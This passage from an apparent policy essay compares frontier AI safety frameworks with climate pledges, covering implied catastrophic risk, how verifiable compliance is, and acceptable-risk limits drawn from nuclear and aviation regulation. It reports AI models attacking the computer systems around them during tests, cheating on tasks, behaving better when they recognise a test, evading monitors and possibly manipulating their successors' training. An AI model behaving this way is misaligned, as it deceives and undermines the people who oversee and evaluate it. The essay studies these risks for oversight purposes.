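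It also tested whether Astra would attack the computer systems around it instead of doing its assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. This is evidence that the new training helped, though models can sometimes recognize a test.

Less than four weeks passed between OpenAI first suspecting that its model might be Critical and deciding that the safeguards were sufficient. An analyst working from the framework in January could not have predicted the date, the length of the pause or how much risk would remain afterwards. An annual estimate would also have missed the period in August when OpenAI had a possibly Critical model but was still building safeguards for it.

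The case also shows that a projection should start before a model's release. OpenAI points out that a misaligned model with advanced cyber abilities could cause harm during development, when only the company's staff are using it. Filters on public requests do not reduce the risk during that period.

### Promises that change within weeks

Anthropic's first four policy versions of 2026 each lasted 27 to 43 days. The fifth, from July, was still in force in mid-November. Many changes were minor, but three updates altered the thresholds.

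In April and again in July, Anthropic revised the threshold for automated research, which it admitted "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision addressed the case where AI tools only prevent a slowdown. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its earlier pace without AI, but AI keeps it at that earlier pace. AI has then doubled the rate of progress relative to what it would have been, but the threshold is not met. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue at the same speed, whereas it wants the threshold to mark the start of a rapid feedback loop.

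The third change, in May, revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. An analyst who forecast in March when Anthropic's models would cross these two thresholds would have had to redo both forecasts by July.

Developers change their AI frameworks too often for analysts to rely on them for as long as they can rely on national climate plans, which last five years. A calculation based on the frameworks in force on one date still gives a clear answer, but within a year it may describe promises that no longer bind anybody. An estimate for the next two years is therefore much more useful than one for the next ten. It also depends far less on the assumed growth rate, and more of it concerns models that developers are already building. Longer projections are better presented as scenarios.

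### Risks that end and risks that last

A developer can end some risks by withdrawing a model. If the model runs only on the developer's own computers, nobody can use it once the developer switches it off. OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model after it played a key role in the Hugging Face attack (Fortune, 2026).

The risk lasts if the developer has published the weights, or if someone has stolen and shared them, because people can keep copies indefinitely and the developer can't add new safeguards to them. Even if developers stopped publishing dangerous models, the published copies would remain available, much as the carbon dioxide already in the air would keep temperatures high for centuries after emissions fell to zero.

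Suppose a developer offers a new hosted model each year and withdraws the old one, and each model creates a 0.1% annual risk. The cumulative risk over ten years is about 1%. If the developer instead publishes the weights of each new model, and each adds a lasting 0.1% to the annual risk, the annual risk reaches 1% in the tenth year and the cumulative risk is about 5.4%. If the developer closes down after ten years, the risk from hosted models disappears, but published models still create a 1% risk every year.

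This example probably overstates how much the old models add. An attacker who can download this year's model has little use for last year's, so the misuse risks overlap. Defenders can also fix the software flaws that an old model knows how to exploit, so its danger may fade faster than the warming effect of carbon dioxide. Biological risks may last longer, because governments can't protect people from a new disease as easily as a company can update its software. The risk from a published model can also grow as people train it further and build better tools around it.

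Theft of a developer's model weights can turn a temporary risk into a lasting one. If thieves have a 5% chance of stealing and publishing the weights each year, the chance that they succeed at least once in ten years is about 40%. At 30% a year, the chance is about 97%. A security standard that looks adequate for one year may be much too weak for ten.

Withdrawing a hosted model doesn't always end the danger, either. Anthropic warns that a misaligned model used inside an AI company could manipulate the training of its successors and the evidence about their safety. The company might switch off the original model without noticing the manipulation. An analyst would then have to count that risk under every later model whose training the original had affected.

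## Checking whether the commitments are kept

Calculating implied risk means assuming that every developer does what it has promised. Climate analysts make the same assumption about governments, but they can test it because governments control only some of the ways to measure emissions.

### How analysts check emissions

Each government compiles a national emissions inventory. Its officials multiply the amount of each polluting activity, such as burning coal in power stations, by an emission factor, the amount of gas that activity typically releases per unit. Under the Paris Agreement, most countries report the results to the United Nations at least every two years. Experts from other countries review the reports, question the calculations and recommend corrections, but they can't punish anyone.

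Outsiders can repeat much of the calculation of emissions from fossil fuels, because companies trade fuel and pay tax on it, and one country's exports appear in another's import records. Estimates of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels typically have an error of around 5% where the statistics are good, but the error can be much larger elsewhere. In 2015 China raised its figures for coal use in some earlier years by as much as 17%. Methane leaks are harder to measure than fuel use. A team led by Ramón Alvarez found in 2018 that American oil and gas operations had released about 60% more methane in 2015 than the official inventory showed.

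Satellites can find large methane leaks. They are less useful for carbon dioxide, because even a big power station adds only slightly to the amount already in the air above it, and clouds block the view.

These methods all have errors, but analysts know roughly how large the errors are, and anyone can measure the gases in the air without the producers' permission. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas that countries had agreed to stop producing by 2010, had been rising for several years. Scientists later used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China.

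### What outsiders can see of a developer

Outsiders can test the models an AI developer has released, read what it publishes and learn about failures that become public. They normally can't see which models its staff use internally, whether its monitoring is running or who can copy the weights. They also have no external measurement that would reveal these things, as atmospheric measurements can reveal emissions.

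The developer may not know whether it is keeping its commitments either. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) says the 11-month gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters affected 133 million exchanges with contractors, and according to rud.is, the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier. An outsider testing the public version of the model would probably have found nothing wrong. OpenAI was not monitoring one of the models involved in a 2026 security breach.

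Small doubts about compliance can matter more than the quality of the promises. Suppose a developer's models create a 1% annual risk of catastrophe without a filter and 0.1% with it. If there is a 20% chance that the filter isn't running, the expected risk is 0.28%. If the developer then promises a filter that is ten times better, cutting the risk with it to 0.01%, the expected risk falls only to about 0.21%, and no improvement to the filter could bring it below 0.2%.

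The harm from a lapse also depends on who knows about it. If 2% of attackers happen to use an unfiltered route, the risk in this example rises from 0.1% to about 0.12%. If all of them learn about the route and can use it, the risk rises to 1%.

### Procedure, safeguard and risk

Checking whether a developer is keeping its commitments on biological weapons can mean checking whether its staff followed the procedure by switching on the filters, testing them on schedule and sending the results to the right committee. It can also mean checking whether the safeguard works against a determined attacker, or whether the risk of a deadly epidemic is as low as the developer says.

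Whether a developer keeps its commitments, whether its safeguards work and whether the risk is low are separate questions. A developer can test its filters exactly on schedule and still release the model even though attackers easily get past the filters. The filters can also work very well while the risk is high because thieves have a good chance of stealing the weights.

An auditor with access to records can usually establish whether staff followed a procedure. Skilled people have to attack a safeguard to find out whether it works. The level of risk is much harder to check, and a few years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that it is low. A developer that claims an annual risk of 0.1% has a 99.5% chance of going five years without a catastrophe if the claim is right, and still has a 95.1% chance if the true risk is 1%.

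Anthropic has an outside party check about once a year whether it has followed the main procedures in its policy. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so Anthropic could pass it while its safeguards were failing.

The policy separately provides for outside experts with no financial interest in Anthropic to review the company's risk reports. They would see an almost complete version of a report, and Anthropic would ask them to publish their comments within 30 days, including any disagreement with its main claims and their opinion of what it removed from the public version. Such a review can address the level of risk directly. Anthropic promised one for when it met its threshold for automated research, so its next risk report should get one.

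Anthropic's employees are another check. At least 200 of them see the full risk reports, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. The company must update its board on these breach reports every quarter. If a breach is confirmed and dangerous, the company must tell the board promptly but is not required to tell the public.

### Promises made to the White House

The most systematic evidence on whether AI companies keep their promises concerns an older set of commitments. In 2023 fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models, sharing information about risks and protecting unreleased weights. Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen companies on each.

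A company scored a point if the researchers could find a document it had published by the end of 2024 showing that it had done what the indicator required. They didn't count leaks, news reports or outside analysis. The average score was 52%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

Companies averaged only 17% on securing model weights, which had three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Eleven companies scored zero on all three, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged a little over 50%.

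The scores measure how much public evidence there is that companies followed the procedures, so the 17% is not the share of promises kept. It may understate that share, because the companies had promised to report publicly under only one of the eight commitments and have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Some of the eleven also hardly develop models of their own. The 17% could also be too high, because a company can publish an impressive description of its security and still be easy to steal from. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require public evidence of compliance, for example in a report after six months.

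### The Future of Life Institute's grades

Seven outside reviewers relied mostly on public documents to grade companies for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute also sent all nine companies a survey, which five completed. Of the four that did not respond, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI received failing grades, while Alibaba did not. Companies with poor practices may be less willing to answer questions, but some of the low grades could also reflect missing information.

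The reviewers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening or dropping promises to pause. This is serious and raises the implied risk, but it isn't evidence of non-compliance, which raises only the actual risk. A single grade that combines promises with conduct can't distinguish weakening a promise from breaking one.

The institute campaigns for much stronger action on AI, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objects that the index penalizes companies that publish their models' weights. The company argues that customers can add the controls they need and that outsiders can scrutinize open models. That scrutiny makes it easier to check a model's behavior, but it doesn't help anyone enforce a safeguard that a user has removed.

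### What METR could check at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report show how much outside reviewers' ability to check a company's claims depends on their access. For their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they described their review as "relatively lightweight". Reviewers in this position have to take many factual statements on trust. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions, but readers would never see a review that a company had blocked, so the published ones may give too favourable a picture.

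METR's staff could draw on their eleven weeks at Anthropic when they reviewed the section on automated research in November. However, Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and the staff did not try out the unreleased models. Even with this access, METR could not determine whether Anthropic had, by July, crossed its threshold for automated research.

In the public version of its risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration below the factor of two that the threshold requires. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was only just below two, and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

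People with weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data could say only that it was plausible the company had crossed its own threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, reading METR's published findings in November, thought it already had. When it is this hard to tell whether a company has crossed a threshold, a framework whose duties depend on that threshold is hard to enforce, even if the company cooperates.

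Readers can check much less than METR could. Anthropic's redactions left them relying on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for implementing its policy, acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. Both points seem right, and they suggest that fuller verification would need a body that can see the evidence without publishing it.

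### Why tests are weaker than gas measurements

AI models sometimes behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes among its limitations that it "may be more prevalent than we believe".

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the real tasks that give it an opportunity, but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 80% of tests, it will misbehave in 1% of tests overall. If its successor misbehaves just as often in real use but recognizes 95% of tests, it will misbehave in only 0.25% of tests and look four times safer.

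Tests of ability have problems too. According to rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research are no longer informative because models score too high on them, and the company is now less confident in rating that risk "low". Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are getting harder to measure.

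METR (2026) had a related difficulty when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The measurement depended heavily on how METR chose to handle the results, even though OpenAI gave it good access, including to a version of the model without the usual safeguards and to the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI also had to approve the published account.

AI developers' results are hard to compare because each developer tests different things in different ways. Developers have no common guidelines like the IPCC's, which governments use to calculate their emissions. OpenAI can therefore publish the share of hacking requests that Astra refused while Anthropic publishes how much its model improved people's laboratory protocols, and nobody can convert one result into the other.

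The security startup Gray Swan offers a partial remedy. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, runs different developers' models through the same tests. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on its task in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

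Two of these models come from Google, and one cheated almost eight times as often as the other, so an analyst shouldn't treat a score for one model as a score for its developer. The cheating rate leaves out most of what the frameworks cover, including help with biological weapons, the security of the weights and the monitoring of unreleased models. It doesn't show how much harm the cheating would do, and a model that recognized the scenarios as tests could get a misleadingly good score. The rate is still useful because the developers didn't choose the measure.

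### Assessors inside OpenAI

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, also points out that many risks depend on the company's own controls, for example on whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

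OpenAI has started to let outside organizations carry out embedded assessments. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the participants.

Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether training encourages models to undermine the company's controls, whether tests can provoke this behavior, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It also expects to test OpenAI's monitors again. In an earlier exercise METR published in October, two researchers found several ways for an AI agent to evade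 them.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture problems such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks like contract work.

These projects mostly address whether safeguards against misalignment work. Apollo's and METR's findings could also change estimates of the risk itself, for example by showing that models had tried to undermine OpenAI's controls. The projects focus on training and internal use, so they will probably reveal little about weapons filters on public models or the theft of weights.

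OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who think the programme falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

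The terms also limit what the public will learn. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI decides on any request for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. This gap matters because some of the risk arises before a model is released. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

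However, Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and it will publish which requests the company refused. It will give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee. Apollo can likewise explain how the limits affected its conclusions. An analyst could use these disclosures to decide how wide an uncertainty range to put around each finding.

### The White House accord and a Standards Authority

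More developers will soon have outside auditors. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes independent audits and internal controls (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation, and President Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

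According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies have agreed to hire auditors by December 31 and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Auditors who check a company against such standards would mainly establish whether it follows its procedures. They could better judge whether its safeguards work if the standards let them test the safeguards by attacking them.

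Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to create their own standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

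Common tests would help most, because they would let analysts compare how well different developers' safeguards work. Certified auditors would check more reliably whether developers follow their procedures. Neither would establish the level of risk, but a shared record of incidents would give analysts better figures for how often safeguards fail.

The companies based the plan on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the industry, but the AI companies haven't yet explained what the new body could do to a member that broke the rules. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA. The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight too, but that effort stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration.

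### What the law can enforce

Some governments have begun to require parts of the system. The dates and requirements below for New York and Illinois come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Rules | Start | Main requirements | What they mainly help to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Whether developers follow procedures |
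| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Whether developers follow procedures |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Undergo an independent audit every year | Whether developers follow procedures |
| EU code of practice | August 2025, with enforcement of the underlying law from August 2026 | Assess risks and safeguards, and justify the remaining risk to a regulator | All three, but the developer sets its own standard for acceptable risk |

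Incident reports also provide some evidence about safeguards, since a serious incident often means that one failed. They can't show that a safeguard works, because a year without incidents may mean only that nobody attacked it or that the developer didn't notice an attack. California also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer that honestly misjudged a risk by a factor of ten probably wouldn't have broken the law.

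A law that makes a developer follow its own framework can give the developer a reason to promise less. A regulator might also hold Anthropic and OpenAI only to their separate legal documents. The promises in their main frameworks, which matter most for implied risk, would then remain unenforceable.

The EU's code goes furthest towards checking the level of risk. It is voluntary, but a company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories have to define how much risk they will accept and explain to the EU's AI Office why the remaining risk from a model falls within that limit. The office can ask for more information and evaluate models itself. Most of this material will stay confidential, so an outside analyst may never see the figures. Meta refused to sign, though the Act still applies to it.

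The penalties differ widely. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that part of the law covers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide revenue.

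## What level of risk to compare the result with, and how to report it

An analyst who estimated the implied risk at, say, 1.4% a year couldn't tell whether that was too high without an acceptable level to compare it with. Climate analysts can compare countries' pledges with the temperature limits in the Paris Agreement, but governments haven't agreed on an acceptable level of risk from AI. Researchers looking for one often start with nuclear power and aviation, where regulators have used numerical risk targets for decades.

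### How nuclear regulators set their levels

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets two levels for each kind of risk and considers anything above the higher one unacceptable. Below the lower one, its inspectors don't seek improvements as long as the risk estimate is credible. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which typically means until further reductions would cost grossly more than they were worth.

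The 2026 consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* puts the levels for one person's risk of dying in an accident at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1 million a year. For accidents at one site that kill 100 or more people, the levels are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year. These levels have no legal force, but if the risk is above the higher one, the operator has to show that it can't practicably reduce the risk further in the short term, and ONR may consider shutting the plant.

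British regulators are more hesitant to set limits on the risk of large accidents, called societal risk, than on the risk to individuals. The Health and Safety Executive's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites that hold dangerous chemicals, describes a policy of not enforcing risk reductions on societal grounds alone. But an estimate of catastrophic AI risk needs a societal limit more than any other kind.

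The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares the risk from reactors with the other risks people face. Under its 1986 policy, a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for someone living nearby, and a plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes the simpler measures that engineers use in practice. Severe damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years. NRC staff struggled to define a "large release" and in 1993 got permission to stop work on a definition.

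These figures apply to each reactor. If a country had 100 reactors that each only just met the core-damage figure, the chance of core damage somewhere in the country would be about 1% a year. Under a limit for each AI developer, the total risk could likewise grow as more companies built dangerous models.

The NRC left sabotage out of its goals because it saw no basis for measuring that risk. This is a serious problem for applying its numbers to AI, because developers' frameworks are largely about people who cause harm on purpose.

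### Where aviation's one in a billion comes from

A failure that would normally destroy an airliner should have a probability of around one in a billion per flight hour, or less. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guide *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces this figure to the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s, British officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that a tenth of them resulted from system faults. They decided that system faults should cause a severe accident on the new aircraft less than once in 10 million flight hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of that limit, which is one in a billion per flight hour.

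The famous figure is therefore the limit for one type of failure. The limit for all types combined was a hundred times higher, so a fleet that flew 10 million hours a year could just meet it and still expect one such accident a year.

The FAA also warns manufacturers not to rely on the number alone. Its rules don't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is calculated to be, and a calculated probability of one in a billion isn't enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed under these rules have been acceptably safe in service.

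British officials could start from an accident rate because enough aircraft had crashed for them to calculate one. Manufacturers can test parts repeatedly to find out how often they fail, and a regulator reviews the results before certifying a design. Nuclear engineers had far fewer severe accidents to study, but they could estimate their likelihood by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other equipment.

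AI risk analysts have no record of catastrophes to start from. They can measure how often a filter fails against today's attackers, but that rate can change as soon as someone finds a new way around the filter. AI developers also mostly decide for themselves whether the remaining risk is low enough.

### Proposed limits for AI

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) make the most developed case for setting such limits. One of their examples is a rule that AI must not make cybercriminals more than Y percentage points more likely to cause X amount of damage. They don't give values for X and Y, and think regulators would be the most legitimate people to set them.

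One proposal is for a company to first decide how much risk is acceptable, then set its thresholds at the capabilities that would exceed that level without safeguards. The company would still make most of its decisions by testing for capabilities, because these are easier to measure than risk. But it would have a reason for each threshold and could treat the risks from weapons and cyberattacks consistently. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

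The same limit gives the company an incentive to produce a low estimate. Because of this, and because current estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. For example, exceeding a threshold might require a company to run more tests or notify a regulator, instead of automatically stopping a release.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers mostly judge each risk separately and rarely explain how they would judge the total. It isn't clear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable, or whether a company could make up for it by reducing another risk, and a limit on total risk would have to settle this.

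European transport regulators sometimes require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones instead of choosing a numerical risk level. This works if the existing systems are safe enough. AI developers use various baselines, including human performance, their own previous models and competitors' models. Ziosi and colleagues warn that such moving baselines could let the total risk rise without anyone noticing.

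*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) observes that if an assessor treats human extinction as infinitely bad, even a negligible chance of it makes the expected harm infinite. A model would then exceed any limit on expected harm, whether its chance of causing extinction was 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 billion. Separate limits on the probability of each size of disaster avoid this problem.

So far, governments have defined a catastrophe more clearly than they have said how often one would be tolerable. California sets a severity threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage but doesn't attach a probability to it. The EU's code of practice lets each company choose its acceptable level of risk but requires a safety margin to allow for tests that miss an ability, models that improve after the assessment and attackers who get around the safeguards. A company that wanted to keep the risk below 1 in 10,000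 and thought its estimate could be ten times too low would need that estimate to be below 1 in 100,000.

A government could also cap each company's risk. In a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government enforces the cap. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which uses the example's numbers in its own model, the caps reduce the chance of catastrophe during a rapid takeoff from 75% to about 40%. These numbers are judgments made for a scenario, and the 40% is what the caps might achieve, not a level anyone has proposed as acceptable.

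### Weighing risk against benefit

Some developers compare a model's risks with its benefits instead of using a fixed limit. Ziosi and colleagues report that Anthropic explicitly weighed the two when setting the deployment standards in its 2025 policy, and that Meta pairs its risk assessments with assessments of benefits.

A model that helps to cure diseases could save many lives, and a risk limit that ignored those lives might do more harm than good. Regulators accept some risk from aircraft and power stations because people want to fly and need electricity.

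But under pure weighing, the acceptable risk rises with the benefits a company expects. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a million people. A developer that expects its models to save 20,000 lives a year could justify an annual risk of up to 2%, and one that expects to save 200,000 could justify up to 20%. The company that makes the forecast also earns money from the release, and the people who would die in the catastrophe aren't necessarily the ones the models would help.

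Ziosi and colleagues think cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to decisions with such high stakes and so much uncertainty. Nuclear regulators do weigh costs against benefits, but mainly for risks below the level they consider unacceptable.

Since there is no limit to compare the result with, the best available substitute is the benefit needed to break even. If each catastrophe killed a million people, an annual risk of 1.4% would mean 14,000 expected deaths a year, so a developer that defended this risk would have to argue that AI saved at least that many lives a year.

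### MIRI's complaint about unearned confidence

Joe Collman, Joe Rogero and William Brewer think developers should have to show this kind of calculation. In an April 2025 essay published by MIRI, they argue that developers' frameworks imply more confidence than the evidence supports. A developer lists the dangers it can foresee, tests for them and carries on if the results look acceptable. This treats the risk from everything missing from the list as negligible, though the developer hasn't estimated it.

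For example, Anthropic's policy at the time left out highly persuasive models because the company didn't yet understand the danger well enough. But the company also promised to make a compelling case that none of the threats it hadn't evaluated posed a substantial risk. According to a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Meta considers a catastrophe plausible only if it can identify a causal pathway and define a scenario it can simulate. This test keeps the company focused on concrete dangers, but it excludes any danger that nobody has thought of.

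The three authors also object that developers often treat a test result as the most a model can do. It shows the least the model can do, since someone may later get more out of it. The authors want each developer to publish its own figures for the total risk and for the residual risk it is willing to accept. They expect critics to dispute these figures, and see that as much of the reason to publish them.

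The best reply to the essay comes from Koessler and colleagues, who wrote before it appeared. If nobody can estimate the risk reliably, a rule based on measurable capabilities may lead to better decisions than a rule based on a guess. A framework that gives no probability can be a rule for acting when the probability is unknown. The NRC reached a similar conclusion about reactors. In 1990, fifteen years after the first systematic study of reactor risk, its commissioners still considered the results too uncertain to use as licensing standards. They later had NRC policy state that safety goals are "goals" and not limits.

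This is a convincing reason not to let an estimate decide whether a company may release a model, but a much weaker reason to keep the estimate private. The NRC published its goals and used risk studies to find weaknesses in its regulations, even though it wouldn't license a plant on the numbers alone. The essay doesn't require the numbers to be in the framework itself, and Koessler and colleagues want companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds, so the two sides disagree mostly about what to do in the meantime. The essay argues that such poor understanding of a possible extinction is itself a reason for extreme caution, and that an honest estimate would probably show that developers should stop.

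Some of what the essay criticizes has changed. Anthropic now writes that it can't on its own guarantee the safety of its most advanced future models, so it is harder to accuse the company of implying that it can. But in admitting that the risk may be high, Anthropic doesn't estimate how high it is.

### Comparing 1.4% with different limits

The table compares the 1.4% from the four-developer example with ONR's levels. The rows on individual risk assume a world population of 8 billion and an equal chance of death for everyone.

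| ONR level | Allowed each year | Result for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accident killing 100 or more, higher level | 1 in 100,000 | 1,400 times too high |
| Accident killing 100 or more, lower level | 1 in 10 million | 140,000 times too high |
| Risk to one person, higher level, if a catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity | 1 in 10,000 | 14 times too high |
| Risk to one person, lower level, if a catastrophe kills 10,000 people | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 57 times below the level |

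If the estimate of 1.4% is wrong by a factor of ten, each ratio changes by a factor of ten. Using ONR's lower level for large accidents instead of its higher one changes the result by a factor of 100. A risk that far exceeds a limit for large accidents can also be well below a limit for individual risk, because 10,000 deaths spread across the whole world add very little to any one person's risk of death.

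The comparison isn't exact. ONR's societal levels apply to a single site, so four developers might reasonably be allowed four times as much risk. The total would then be 350 times what the higher level allows. But those levels cover accidents that kill as few as 100 people, and a limit for disasters that kill thousands should presumably be stricter.

For risks this far above a limit, a ratio is more informative than a subtraction, which is how climate analysts report their gap. Subtracting either of the societal levels from 1.4% leaves almost exactly 1.4 percentage points, even though safeguards would have to remove 99.93% of the remaining risk to meet one and 99.9993% to meet the other.

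The choice of limit also affects which remedy seems sufficient. If Developer D, which has no framework, adopted Developer A's safeguards, the total risk would fall to about 0.5% a year. That would meet a limit of 0.5% a year, and the main problem would be D's lack of a framework. But if the limit were 1 in 100,000 a year, the total would still be 500 times the limit. Developer A's risk alone would be 100 times the limit, so even the most careful company's promises would be far too weak.

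### Forms of report

A single number such as 1.4% a year is easy to remember and to compare with a limit or with last year's result. But readers can mistake it for a measurement, and they can't see from it that most of the risk comes from one developer, or that the figure assumes every developer keeps its promises. An annual figure can also hide short periods of high risk. If the risk ran at an annual rate of 0.4% for eleven months and 12% for one, the average would still be about 1.4%. ONR tells its inspectors not to accept such averaging as the sole justification for a period of heightened risk.

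The total also covers only the disasters that someone has imagined. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes a way to imagine more. One group writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, and insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate the probability and cost of each. This would make the list longer but, according to the paper, can't remove the underlying uncertainty. A report should therefore describe its total as the risk from the scenarios it includes.

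Reporting the result as a range shows how much it depends on the assumptions. In the four-developer example, the risk is 1.0% if the developers' risks overlap completely, 1.4% if they are independent, and about 4.9% if the tests that three of the developers rely on have missed something important. All three figures are at least 1,000 times ONR's higher level for large accidents, so the risk exceeds that level under any of these assumptions. If the limit were 2%, whether the risk exceeded it would depend on whether the tests had missed something important.

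Printing each result next to the assumption that produces it is safer than publishing "1.0% to 4.9%" alone. People tend to remember the middle of a range or the end that suits them. They may also assume the truth lies inside the range, which covers only the assumptions the analyst chose to vary.

Reporting each type of risk separately suits the evidence better, because analysts know much more about cybercrime than about loss of control. The EU's code lets companies express an estimate as a probability, a score or a description such as "moderate", so a report could use numbers for cyberattacks and words for the rest. Readers could then see which safeguards need the most work, but they might overlook the total. If half of each developer's risk in the example comes from misuse and half from loss of control, and all the risks are independent, the combined risk across developers is about 0.7%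 for each type. Both would meet a 1% limit per type, but the total of 1.4% would exceed a 1% limit on the overall risk.

In 1985 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advisory committee supported the principle that no single issue should account for more than about a tenth of the risk allowed by a safety goal. If the same principle were applied to AI, an overall risk limit of 1% would allow about 0.1% for any one type of attack or failure.

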